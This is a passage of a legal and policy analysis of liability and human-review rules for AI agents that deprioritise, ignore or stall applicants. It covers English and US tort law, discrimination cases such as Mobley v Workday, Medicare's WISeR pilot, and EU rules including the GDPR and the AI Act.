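The doctrine may still help an office choose between kinds of review. If an agent is about to take away something a person already has, the office needs a strong justification before the agent acts, which is a good reason for an approval gate. When the agent withholds help, a later check can be enough if it comes while the office can still put things right. The moral case for a gate is therefore strongest when an agent would stop benefits or cancel appointments. A gate on denials has to be justified in other ways, such as by showing that a refusal is final and easy to check.

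## When the law holds someone liable for an omission

English negligence law makes roughly the distinction philosophers make between doing harm and allowing it. A person who leaves someone else worse off may have to pay compensation, but a person who fails to help usually doesn't. Discrimination law largely ignores this distinction, and courts can order public bodies to act when they have done nothing. An applicant whom the housing office's agent never contacts might therefore have no claim in negligence but a good one under discrimination or public law. The claim would be against the office or its software supplier, because an AI agent is not a legal person and can't owe anyone a duty.

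### The English rule

Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall's car skidded on black ice in Buckinghamshire and rolled into a ditch. Kendall tried to flag down a passing van and then phoned the police. The officers who came swept debris off the road, put out a "slow" sign and asked for a gritter without saying it was urgent. After an ambulance had taken Kendall away, they picked up the sign and left. About 20 minutes later, another driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers.

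Tindall's widow sued the police for negligence. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public but dismissed the claim. A negligence claim needs a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the person harmed. People owe each other a duty not to make matters worse, but they generally have no duty to confer a benefit, which includes protecting someone from a danger they did not create. The same rule applies to public authorities, even when a statute requires them to protect the public.

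To apply the rule, the court compares the claimant's position with a baseline of how they would have fared if the defendant had never begun the activity. This amounts to choosing "do nothing" as the default action in the formula for counterfactual harm.

Leggatt and Burrows also advise looking at the defendant's activity as a whole. Suppose a driver parks on a hill without applying the handbrake, and the car rolls into another car. The driver made matters worse, even though failing to apply a handbrake looks like an omission, because the damage would not have happened if the driver had never driven there. By the same reasoning, someone who acts carelessly while helping another person is not liable if that person would have fared just as badly without the help.

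The widow's best argument was that the police had made matters worse by displacing Kendall, who would otherwise have kept warning drivers. The court accepted the underlying principle, which no earlier English case had clearly applied. Under this "interference principle", someone who knows or ought to know that they have deterred someone else from helping must take reasonable steps to provide that help. The judges compared this with a case in which a fire brigade turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire then destroyed the building. They also said an earlier court had been wrong to throw out a claim against the coastguard for sending a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area.

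The claim failed because Kendall told the police nothing to suggest that he had been warning other drivers or meant to continue. The officers saw him as an injured motorist who needed an ambulance, so they could not have foreseen that their arrival would end a rescue attempt.

The commentary *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse* criticises the judgment for leaving the role of knowledge unclear. On one reading, the police made matters worse but owed no duty because they couldn't have known it. On another, their ignorance means that they didn't make matters worse at all. The result was the same here, but the commentary warns that later courts might treat a defendant as having done more to cause a harm because the harm was more foreseeable. For an office that uses an AI agent, that would blur a useful distinction between whether its software displaced other help and whether anyone there should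 have realised.

The general rule has exceptions. A defendant may have to protect someone after assuming responsibility for them, usually by promising, in words or by conduct, to take care. Special control over the source of danger can also create a duty, as when a nursery let a three-year-old run into the road and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid the child. Some academics say a defendant's status could also be enough. None of these exceptions helped Tindall's widow, because the police had never communicated with her husband or taken control of the ice, and earlier decisions rule out a duty based on police status alone.

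### Four cases about delay and priority

*East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941) is the classic case of stalling. After a high tide broke a sea wall, a public authority repaired it so badly that the land behind it stayed under water for 178 days. With reasonable skill, the repair would have taken 14 days. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the authority was not liable to the landowners for the extra 164 days, because without its help the flood would have lasted at least as long.

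*Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015) involved something like a ranking error. A woman phoned the emergency number and said that her former partner was coming back to kill her. Police should have responded within about five minutes, but staff logged the call at a lower priority. She called again 15 minutes later and screamed, and officers arrived to find that he had stabbed her to death. The Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim by five votes to two. Logging the wrong priority was an act, but the court still treated the case as a failure to protect. The call handler had promised only to pass the call on.

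In *Kent v Griffiths* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service had assumed responsibility for a patient it had promised to help. A doctor called for an ambulance at 4.25 pm because the patient was having an asthma attack. When the service was called twice more, it said the ambulance would arrive within minutes, but the ambulance came at 5.05, after she had stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. Without those assurances, somebody would have driven her to hospital in time.

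In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), liability did not depend on a promise. A hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a triage nurse would have examined him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the hospital had a duty not to give misleading information that could foreseeably cause physical injury. Leggatt and Burrows explain that this duty falls under the ordinary rule against making matters worse, so it needs no exception to the general rule against liability for omissions.

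A long wait and a wrong priority created no liability in these cases. Inaccurate information about the wait did.

### Replacing a service and adding one

No English court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent, so what follows applies the reasoning in *Tindall* and is not settled law. Suppose an applicant loses her home in winter, sleeps outside and becomes seriously ill, and that an answer from the office would have prevented it. The table shows how the baseline might work.

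| What happened | What would have happened without the activity | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| The office added an agent that finds people in need, and it never wrote to her | Nobody would have written to her | Very probably none |
| The agent replaced the office's caseworkers, who would have answered her | The office would have offered no service | Probably none |
| The agent took on her case, and a charity foreseeably stopped helping her | The charity would have helped | Possible |
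| The agent told her that a decision was days away, so she stayed put | She would have looked for shelter elsewhere | Quite likely |

The replaced service is the hardest of these. Her lawyer would argue that the relevant activity was the switch to an agent, because without it she would have had an answer. The office would reply that the activity was its whole housing service, and that she was no worse off than if the service had never existed. An earlier decision cited in *Tindall* favours the office. A highway authority had painted "slow" on a road before a sharp crest and let the word wear away, and the House of Lords held that it had no duty to repaint it. Once the marking had gone, drivers were back where they had been before the authority chose to help.

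The answer might change if a different organisation had provided the old service. Leggatt and Burrows treat the coastguard and the Royal Navy as separate for this purpose because each is a distinct legal person. If a company's agent takes over enquiries that a charity used to answer, the company can't say that the charity's work was a benefit the company was free to withdraw. A company that replaces a city's caseworkers is also legally separate from the city, but it could reply that the city chose to stop helping.

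Even a good argument about the baseline may not establish liability. The duty in these cases concerns physical harm, and many disappointed housing applicants suffer only financial loss or distress. In *O'Rourke v Camden* (1997), the House of Lords also held that a homeless man could not claim damages for a council's failure to house him as the statute required. Parliament had left such disputes mainly to judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

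The rules also give an office a reason to send applicants fewer messages. If an agent writes "We will contact you within two days" and then fails to follow up, the office is exposed to a claim like Kent's, whereas it faces very little risk of liability if the agent never writes. It would be better to make the messages accurate, because a truthful estimate of the wait helps the applicant and avoids the mistake in *Darnley*.

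### Undertakings and special relationships in the United States

American courts also start from the rule that nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger. The exceptions appear in the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute that many state courts follow. Under section 323 of the second Restatement of Torts, someone who undertakes to provide services needed to protect another person must use reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness if it increased the risk of that harm or if the harm happened because the other person relied on them.

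Section 324A extends this to third parties and fits a software supplier's position more closely. It covers someone who provides services to one party and should recognise that those services are necessary to protect another. Increased risk or reliance is again enough for liability, and so is having undertaken to perform a duty that the client owed to the third party. If a landlord has a duty to deal with reports of gas leaks and hires a company whose agent leaves one unread, an injured tenant may have a claim against the company without showing that the agent made the leak worse. This is broader than asking only whether the tenant would have been better off if the company had never been involved.

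Some relationships create a duty without any promise. Carriers must protect their passengers, schools their pupils and jailers their prisoners. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient can create a duty to protect the patient's intended victim.

Public offices are harder to sue because, in many states, a duty owed to the public at large is not a duty to any individual. Under *Cuffy v. City of New York* (1987), New York makes an exception when officials have taken on a duty to act for someone through promises or conduct, know that inaction could lead to harm, and have had direct contact with the injured person, who had good reason to rely on them. An applicant whom the housing agent has told to wait for a caseworker might meet these conditions, but the 550 applicants who heard nothing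 almost certainly wouldn't.

### When a failure to act is a crime

Criminal law rarely applies to ordinary neglect, but it does specify when an omission can count as an act. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in an English house fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Although he had started the fire by accident, he had a duty to do what he could to limit the damage once he realised what he had done.

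In 2009 the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to manslaughter in *R v Evans*, where a woman had supplied heroin to her half-sister and then failed to get help when her half-sister overdosed. If a manager's agent wrongly tells a tenant that a faulty boiler is safe, and the manager discovers the error and says nothing, the manager could be in a comparable position. This supports the philosophers who think that people have a stronger duty to undo their own harm than to help a stranger. Knowledge also matters, since Miller's offence depended on his waking up.

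Under the general rule in section 13 of the German Criminal Code, someone who fails to prevent a result that forms part of an offence, such as a death, is punishable only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and the omission is equivalent to committing the offence by an act. German lawyers call a person with such a duty a guarantor. The duty can come from a family relationship, taking on someone's protection, or having created the danger. A court can choose to impose a lighter sentence for the omission than it would for an act.

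Bystanders in Germany have a lesser duty. Under section 323c, anyone who fails to give necessary and reasonable help in an emergency can go to prison for up to a year, even if they have no connection to the victim. German law separates a stranger's failure to help from a guarantor's much more clearly than it separates omissions from acts. By that reasoning, an office that has taken charge of someone's safety should not be treated much more leniently for a harmful omission than for a harmful act.

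### Failing to hire and failing to refer

Discrimination statutes commonly mention omissions explicitly. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful for an employer to "fail or refuse to hire" someone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employment agency may not "fail or refuse to refer" someone for a job on those grounds. In the UK's Equality Act 2010, references to an act include omissions, whether deliberate omissions, refusals or simple failures. The Act applies to services as well as jobs, so a housing office can discriminate by not providing a service.

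These statutes can treat acts and omissions alike because the test is how the defendant treats other people. An employer that interviews nobody does not discriminate, but if it interviews only white applicants because they are white, the others have a claim, even though it owed none of them an interview. Similarly, an office that says it ranks applicants by need gives them a claim to be compared fairly.

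The Equality Act also sets out when an omission happens, which affects the deadline for suing. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, someone is treated as deciding not to do something when they do an act inconsistent with doing it, or when the period in which they might reasonably have been expected to do it runs out. If an applicant needed an appointment that month, the inconsistent act could be giving the last slot to someone else. If the agent never replies, the omission could date from when a reply was reasonably due. A court can identify that date even if the agent's log has no entry for it.

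Under the American theory of disparate impact, a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. As *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains, the claimant identifies a practice that looks neutral but has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without the same effect.

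In the earlier example of two equally needy groups of 500, one group got 117 appointments and the other got 83. If both groups had the same chance of getting an appointment, a gap that large would arise in fewer than one month in a hundred, so a single month's figures could support the statistical part of a claim. If the appointments were job interviews, the second group's selection rate would be about 70% of the first's, which is also below the 80% threshold that US agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. The health software that predicted cost instead of need had an obvious alternative, since changing what it predicted removed most of the bias.

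Discrimination law covers some of the most serious ranking errors but leaves out many others, because it protects people only on listed grounds. If the housing agent wrongly passes over 60 people at random, or because they write short letters, none of them has a discrimination claim unless the practice disadvantages a protected group.

### Mobley v Workday

In the leading American case about AI screening, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which scores applicants for employers, discriminated by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*).

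Workday had argued that it recommended nobody, partly because its software could not reject an applicant without some involvement by the employer. Lin replied that the claim was about taking part in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. One tool rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If the employer received a "low" score, the applicant could count as having been denied a recommendation. An approval gate on rejections would not have caught the scoring step, even though a low score could be enough to bring a person into the lawsuit.

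Lin also set a low threshold for the injury. Applicants who want the court to stop the practice need only show that they lost the chance to compete on an equal footing and plan to apply again. They don't have to show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications may matter if they ask for damages. Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent if its software only applied the employer's own criteria, like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age.

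In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, a company that screens applicants for employers can be directly liable for its own part in the process.

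A claim may be hard to prove. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that another judge in the case refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had prepared the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. A supplier may therefore hold the best evidence of how its rankings affect different groups while the people it ranked can't see it.

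In September, BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs were seeking to sue on behalf of a class. A class includes everyone who fits its definition, whereas people must choose to join the age collective. More than 15,000 had joined by 10 November, when Workday asked the court to break up the collective and reject the proposed classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined, and that employers made the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

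Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable point about individual stories, but it is less useful for judging whether the software discriminates, since the paired audits of employers found gaps in response rates that no single case could reveal. Settling the question would require comparing scores and outcomes across age groups.

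The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A hearing on the class and the collective is set for 9 March 2027. In another Californian case, against Eightfold AI, the plaintiffs allege that the company compiled reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent and ranked them by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive.

Federal agencies are less likely to bring disparate impact cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop relying on the theory. The commission had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. The order didn't change the statutes, so private lawsuits can continue, but applicants can't easily bring one if they don't know that software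 ranked them.

### Court orders to end a delay

A person still waiting for an answer may want a decision more than compensation. Section 706(1) of the US Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel federal agencies to take action they have unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. A city's housing office would come under state law, but many states have similar procedures.

The main limits on claims against an agency for failing to act come from *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a 2004 US Supreme Court case about off-road vehicles on federal land. Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to stop the vehicles from damaging areas that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The bureau had a legal duty to preserve the areas but could choose how. The Court held that such a claim can succeed only if the agency failed to take a discrete action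 that the law required.

Under this test, an applicant with a legal right to a decision could ask a court to order the agency to make one, but the court would not usually tell the agency what to decide. A general complaint that an AI agent manages the queue unfairly would probably fail, because running a fair queue is not a discrete action. The Court also distinguished a failure to act from a denial, in which an agency formally refuses a request. A person whose case is pending can therefore have a legal complaint without waiting for a refusal.

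Courts are nevertheless reluctant to help one applicant at the expense of others. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a drug company complained that the Food and Drug Administration had missed the statutory deadline for acting on Barr's applications. A federal appeals court agreed about the delay but refused to order faster action, because moving Barr to the front would push everyone else back, much as Kleinrock's conservation law implies. This reasoning is weaker when an office has stopped work altogether, as the US tax agency did for 13 months, or when the applicant needs only a short message.

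European Union law has a more formal procedure for challenging inaction by the EU's own institutions. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person must first call on the institution to act. If it has not defined its position within two months, they have two more months to bring a case. Individuals can use the procedure only when the institution has failed to address a binding act to them. A clear refusal normally ends the failure to act, and the person may then be able to challenge the refusal.

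A refusal can help someone stuck in a queue because it gives them a decision to contest. But the procedure begins with a letter from the person affected, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that an institution owes them a decision.

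## Which events trigger human review in existing rules

Courts usually consider an omission only after someone has lost out. Some laws and public programmes instead require a person to make or check a decision in which software plays a part. Lawmakers have chosen different triggers for this requirement. Some named particular outcomes, such as a denied treatment or a suspended account, while others chose the effect on the person or the purpose of the software.

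### Medicare's gate on denials

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began testing a stricter system in six states. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. In each state, a private company uses AI to help review doctors' requests. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews their claim before Medicare pays it.

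WISeR has an approval gate much like the housing office's. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request before the company issues a "non-affirmation", which is a refusal of coverage. Approvals don't need a clinician, and CMS wants as many "auto-approvals" as possible, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

A company can also dismiss a request, for example because the patient's Medicare number is invalid or the request duplicates an earlier one. Nobody reviews a dismissed request for medical need. A doctor who hears nothing and asks again may therefore get a dismissal while the first request is still waiting for a decision.

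CMS also expects WISeR decisions within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. The company consults a clinician about whether a request is that urgent, so a person takes part in one decision about priority.

The time limit covers only the company's own work. Doctors also need a tracking number for their claims, and Medicare's regional contractor can take 24 to 36 hours to create it. Healthcare Dive's *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026) reports that 31 House Democrats asked CMS in June how long doctors wait for that number after the decision, because the published standard appeared to leave out this wait.

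### Longer waits in Washington State

In April 2026, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, claimed that patients in Washington State were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures covered by WISeR, up from about two weeks. The figures came from a survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. At the University of Washington's hospitals, responses took an average of 15 to 20 days, compared with the three-day standard, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections.

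Cantwell is a Democrat who opposes the pilot, and the hospitals have to pay for the extra paperwork. The report is also careless in places. It describes the four to eight weeks as the time to get approval in one passage and as the time to complete the procedure in another. It also gives the standard for urgent requests as one day, while CMS's guide gives two. The university's figure is less ambiguous because it measures only how long a response took.

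CMS told Healthcare Dive that it would take corrective action against companies that missed its requirements. It also said that requests could take longer through a regional contractor and that it had no evidence of inappropriate denials. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the delays "unacceptable" but said the cause was "probably kinks in the system", according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*.

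Records released since then support the hospitals' complaint about delay, in other states as well as Washington. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the documents, found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters from CMS to four of the six companies. On 6 February, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to the Arizona company after learning that the company had sent no decision letters.

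CMS also found that Virtix Health, the company in Washington, had missed the 72-hour limit, and required a plan to correct this, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The finding was about lateness, not the AI's accuracy. In June, Virtix had said it had received no such plan.

Most of these records date from the pilot's first few months, so they don't show whether waits are still as long. Hanson also points out that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed, although doctors in Ohio complained to CMS about patients left in pain.

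### Slow processing and deliberate stalling

The evidence so far fits slow processing better than deliberate stalling. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company blamed technical problems and a late start. The Ohio company probably wasn't trying to delay care either, since EFF reports that it warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

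The payment rules also give companies little reason to delay deciding a new request. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the savings when it refuses coverage and the refusal stands. It earns nothing from an undecided request, and late decisions can reduce its pay, though EFF found that poor quality scores cut pay by only 5–10%.

The company's incentive changes after a refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company loses its payment if a resubmission succeeds. It could therefore keep the payment by answering slowly, if the delay leads the doctor to give up. In a letter to Kennedy, the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2026) alleged that the system rewards delay as well as denial. Neither EFF nor Hanson reports evidence that a company has delayed answers for this reason.

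CMS considers a company's motive when deciding whether to punish it, but patients wait just as long whatever the motive. Delay can also change the order in which patients get treatment. In the Washington survey, hospitals reported increasingly scheduling care by when approval arrived instead of by clinical need.

The clinician gate did not apply to the request that waited 83 days, because it covers only requests that a company is about to refuse. The time standard did apply, but its penalties fall on the company. Under the guide's rules on time frames, an overdue request is not sent to a clinician or approved by default.

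Some people also doubt how well the gate works for refusals. Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, reports that doctors told the state medical association that a trained physician would never have made some of the denials. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. That doesn't prove the review was careless, since many of the requests may have fallen outside Medicare's rules.

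### Delay and modification in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, treats delaying care the same way as denying it. The law applies to health plans and health insurers. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide whether care is medically necessary.

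California law already treated delay as a decision before SB 1120. According to a California State Assembly analysis, existing law allowed a licensed professional to "approve, modify, delay, or deny" a request. SB 1120 bars software from modifying, delaying or denying a request on medical grounds.

The ban on AI decisions is limited to decisions about medical necessity. It appears to forbid an insurer's software from putting a knee operation at the back of the queue because it rates the operation as less necessary than others. But if the request sits unread because the insurer has too few staff, nobody has judged medical necessity, and the ban probably doesn't apply.

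A separate time limit covers some of these cases. *California SB 1120* (2024) gives an insurer at most 72 hours to decide on a request when a longer wait could endanger the patient's health. However, this period starts only once the insurer has the information it reasonably needs and has asked for. If the housing office had a similar rule, the time limit would not have started for the 250 applicants whom its agent asked for another document. An applicant could argue that the request was unreasonable, but somebody would first have to look at the request.

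Other states have different rules, according to a summary by the American Medical Association (AMA). In Arizona, a medical director must individually review any denial based on medical necessity. Texas prohibits automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part. Nebraska's law covers more outcomes than Texas's because it includes delay and modification as well as denial. But it allows software more influence over each decision, since it only prohibits an algorithm from being the sole basis.

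### Suspended accounts and missing deliveries

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, so a platform can't lawfully let software suspend a courier and have a person review the suspension afterwards.

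The same clause covers "any other decision of equivalent detriment", which might include a low ranking. Suppose a courier normally gets 60 deliveries a week, and the app starts offering jobs to other couriers first, until this one gets only six. The account is still open, but losing 90% of the work is close to a suspension in practice.

But the app may never have decided to cut the courier's work by 90%. It gave 54 deliveries to other couriers, one at a time, and losing one delivery is much less serious than losing an account. A court could look at the total, treat the lowering of the courier's priority as the decision, or find no decision of equivalent detriment. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

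For ordinary task allocation, the directive relies mostly on checks after the event. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that affect their access to jobs. They must also explain a decision on request and, if the worker asks for a review, reply within two weeks. At least every two years, they must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how such decisions affect workers. This evaluation could reveal the 54 missing deliveries even if the courier never complained.

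Review on request tends to reach few people. According to Howie, 82% of patients in private Medicare plans don't pursue the matter after a first denial, although more than 75% of appealed denials are overturned. Those patients knew they had been refused, whereas a courier who gets fewer offers may think business is slow.

### Significant effects under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It doesn't list specific outcomes such as denial or suspension. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises these decisions must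 include suitable safeguards.

Because the trigger is an effect, it could in principle cover someone who never received a refusal. But the effect must come from a "decision", and the EU's Court of Justice considered what that word means in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan on the basis of a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

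The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have ended up without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not have explained SCHUFA's score.

By this reasoning, the housing agent's ranking is probably a decision even though it refuses nobody, because the office gives appointments to the top 200 without further thought. Article 22 might also cover failing to contact someone because of a low score. It fits less well when the agent never opened an application, because the agent has not evaluated anything about that person. A stalled case is also doubtful, unless the agent chose to set it aside and the wait itself had a serious effect.

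*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) had already examined how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages. One problem it identifies is that an organisation may give some people real human attention and leave others entirely to software. In the housing office, a caseworker meets 200 applicants and nobody looks at the 550 whom the agent ranks low. An official could truthfully say that caseworkers take part in the process, even though it is fully automated for those 550.

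Binns and Veale also ask which step counts as the decision when an early step rules out later options. If software draws up a shortlist and a caseworker chooses freely from it, a human makes the final choice, but the people left off the list can't benefit from it. Looking for human involvement only in the final step would miss this. They also ask whether a step counts as significant because of what it could do to people or only because of what it did to the person complaining. They doubt that courts can find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic systems.

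Two years later, the SCHUFA ruling answered part of the question by holding that an early score can count as the decision. It didn't settle how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Reviewers who approve almost everything unread would have trouble meeting that standard.

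### Reasons for a demotion

The EU's Digital Services Act is unusual because it names one form of deprioritising: demotion, in which a service moves a post down a feed or a list of search results. Under Article 17, when a hosting service demotes a user's post or otherwise restricts its visibility because the post is illegal or breaks the service's terms, the service must give the user reasons and state whether it used automated means.

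The duty to give reasons makes a later human review possible, though it doesn't require a person to review the decision before it takes effect. Users of all but the smallest platforms can complain about a demotion, and the platform must not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Without the notice, many users would not know they had anything to complain about. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that the social network X had breached the duty to give reasons when it limited the visibility of a user's account without properly explaining why. In a separate ruling, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR.

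A platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules must explain the decision to the author. It doesn't have to explain a low ranking to the author if its software predicted that few people would want to read the post, even if the post loses just as many readers. In that case, the platform only has to publish the main factors in its recommendations.

A housing office with this kind of rule would have to write to an applicant it ranked low for suspected fraud, but not to one it ranked low for less urgent need. The distinction is defensible because a suspicion of fraud is an accusation that the applicant may want to answer. But the rule would leave nearly all of the 550 applicants uninformed.

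### Triage, dispatch and job applications

The EU's AI Act applies according to what a system is used for, whether or not a particular event occurs. Its list of high-risk uses includes several kinds of ranking, such as sorting emergency patients, setting priorities for ambulances and other emergency services, and filtering job applications. The list also includes software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

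The list of high-risk systems even includes software that places targeted job advertisements. The people this software harms never see the advertisement and have made no application that anyone could refuse or leave pending.

The housing agent may also be on the list, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. Choosing who gets an appointment isn't quite the same as evaluating eligibility, but nobody can get help from this office without an appointment. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as purely preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. An agent that scores applicants by their circumstances almost certainly profiles them.

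For systems on the list, the Act requires human oversight, but not approval of each result. The developer must design the system so that people can understand and override its output or stop the system. The organisation using it must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. In an emergency department, a nurse must therefore be able to change a patient's priority but need not approve every ranking. This makes sense where approval would take longer than the patient can safely wait.

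The duties for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states then both backed a new start date of 2 December 2027. It will therefore take time to learn how organisations carry out this kind of oversight.

### How each rule treats the three harms

In the table, "later check" means that a person may review the matter afterwards, usually on request. The entries on the Platform Work Directive and the GDPR partly depend on questions that courts have not answered.

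| Rule | Trigger | Deprioritising | Non-contact | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISeR | Refusal of coverage | Only when a clinician advises on urgency | No | No, but a time standard applies to the company |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or modification on medical grounds | If it delays care on those grounds | No | If on medical grounds; a time limit covers some other cases |
| Platform Work Directive | Restriction, suspension, termination or equivalent detriment | If the loss is equivalent; otherwise a later check | As for deprioritising, when the app stops offering work | Only a two-week limit for answering review requests |
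| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Yes, if the outcome depends heavily on it | Possibly, if it follows from a score | Doubtful |
| Digital Services Act | Demotion for illegality or breaking the terms | Notice, then a later check | No | No |
| AI Act | Use of AI for a listed purpose | Yes, through oversight of the system | For job advertisements, and where it follows from a listed use | Not specifically |

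Deprioritising is the easiest of the three for these rules to cover, probably because a ranking leaves a score or an order that someone can examine. Stalling is the hardest to cover without a time limit, and none of the rules would require a person to look at an application just because nobody had touched it for a month.

### The price of a broad trigger

Broad triggers cover more of these harms, but they make it less clear when a person has to be involved. Under Article 22, an organisation first has to work out whether it has made a decision. A company under WISeR knows when it is about to refuse coverage, because it has to send a letter. It can therefore count its refusals and hire enough clinicians to review them, and an auditor can check whether a clinician looked at each one.

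The test in the SCHUFA case, whether a decision draws strongly on an automated score, can be hard to apply to a ranking. Suppose caseworkers choose 200 people for appointments from the agent's ranked list of 1,000. If they pick 196 of the agent's top 200, they have clearly drawn strongly on the ranking. If they ignored it and chose at random, they would pick about 40 of the top 200. If they pick 120, that is three times as many as chance would produce, but the other 80 appointments go to people ranked lower. The ruling sets no threshold, so the office's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Article 22 applies.

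The word "delay" in California's SB 1120 creates a similar problem. When software moves urgent requests forward, the others wait longer. Read literally, the law might require a clinician's judgement on each request that is moved back, which would defeat much of the purpose of sorting them. It seems more sensible to count a request as delayed only if it misses its time limit, but this would allow an insurer to answer some patients in an hour and those its software ranks as less needy on the last permitted day.

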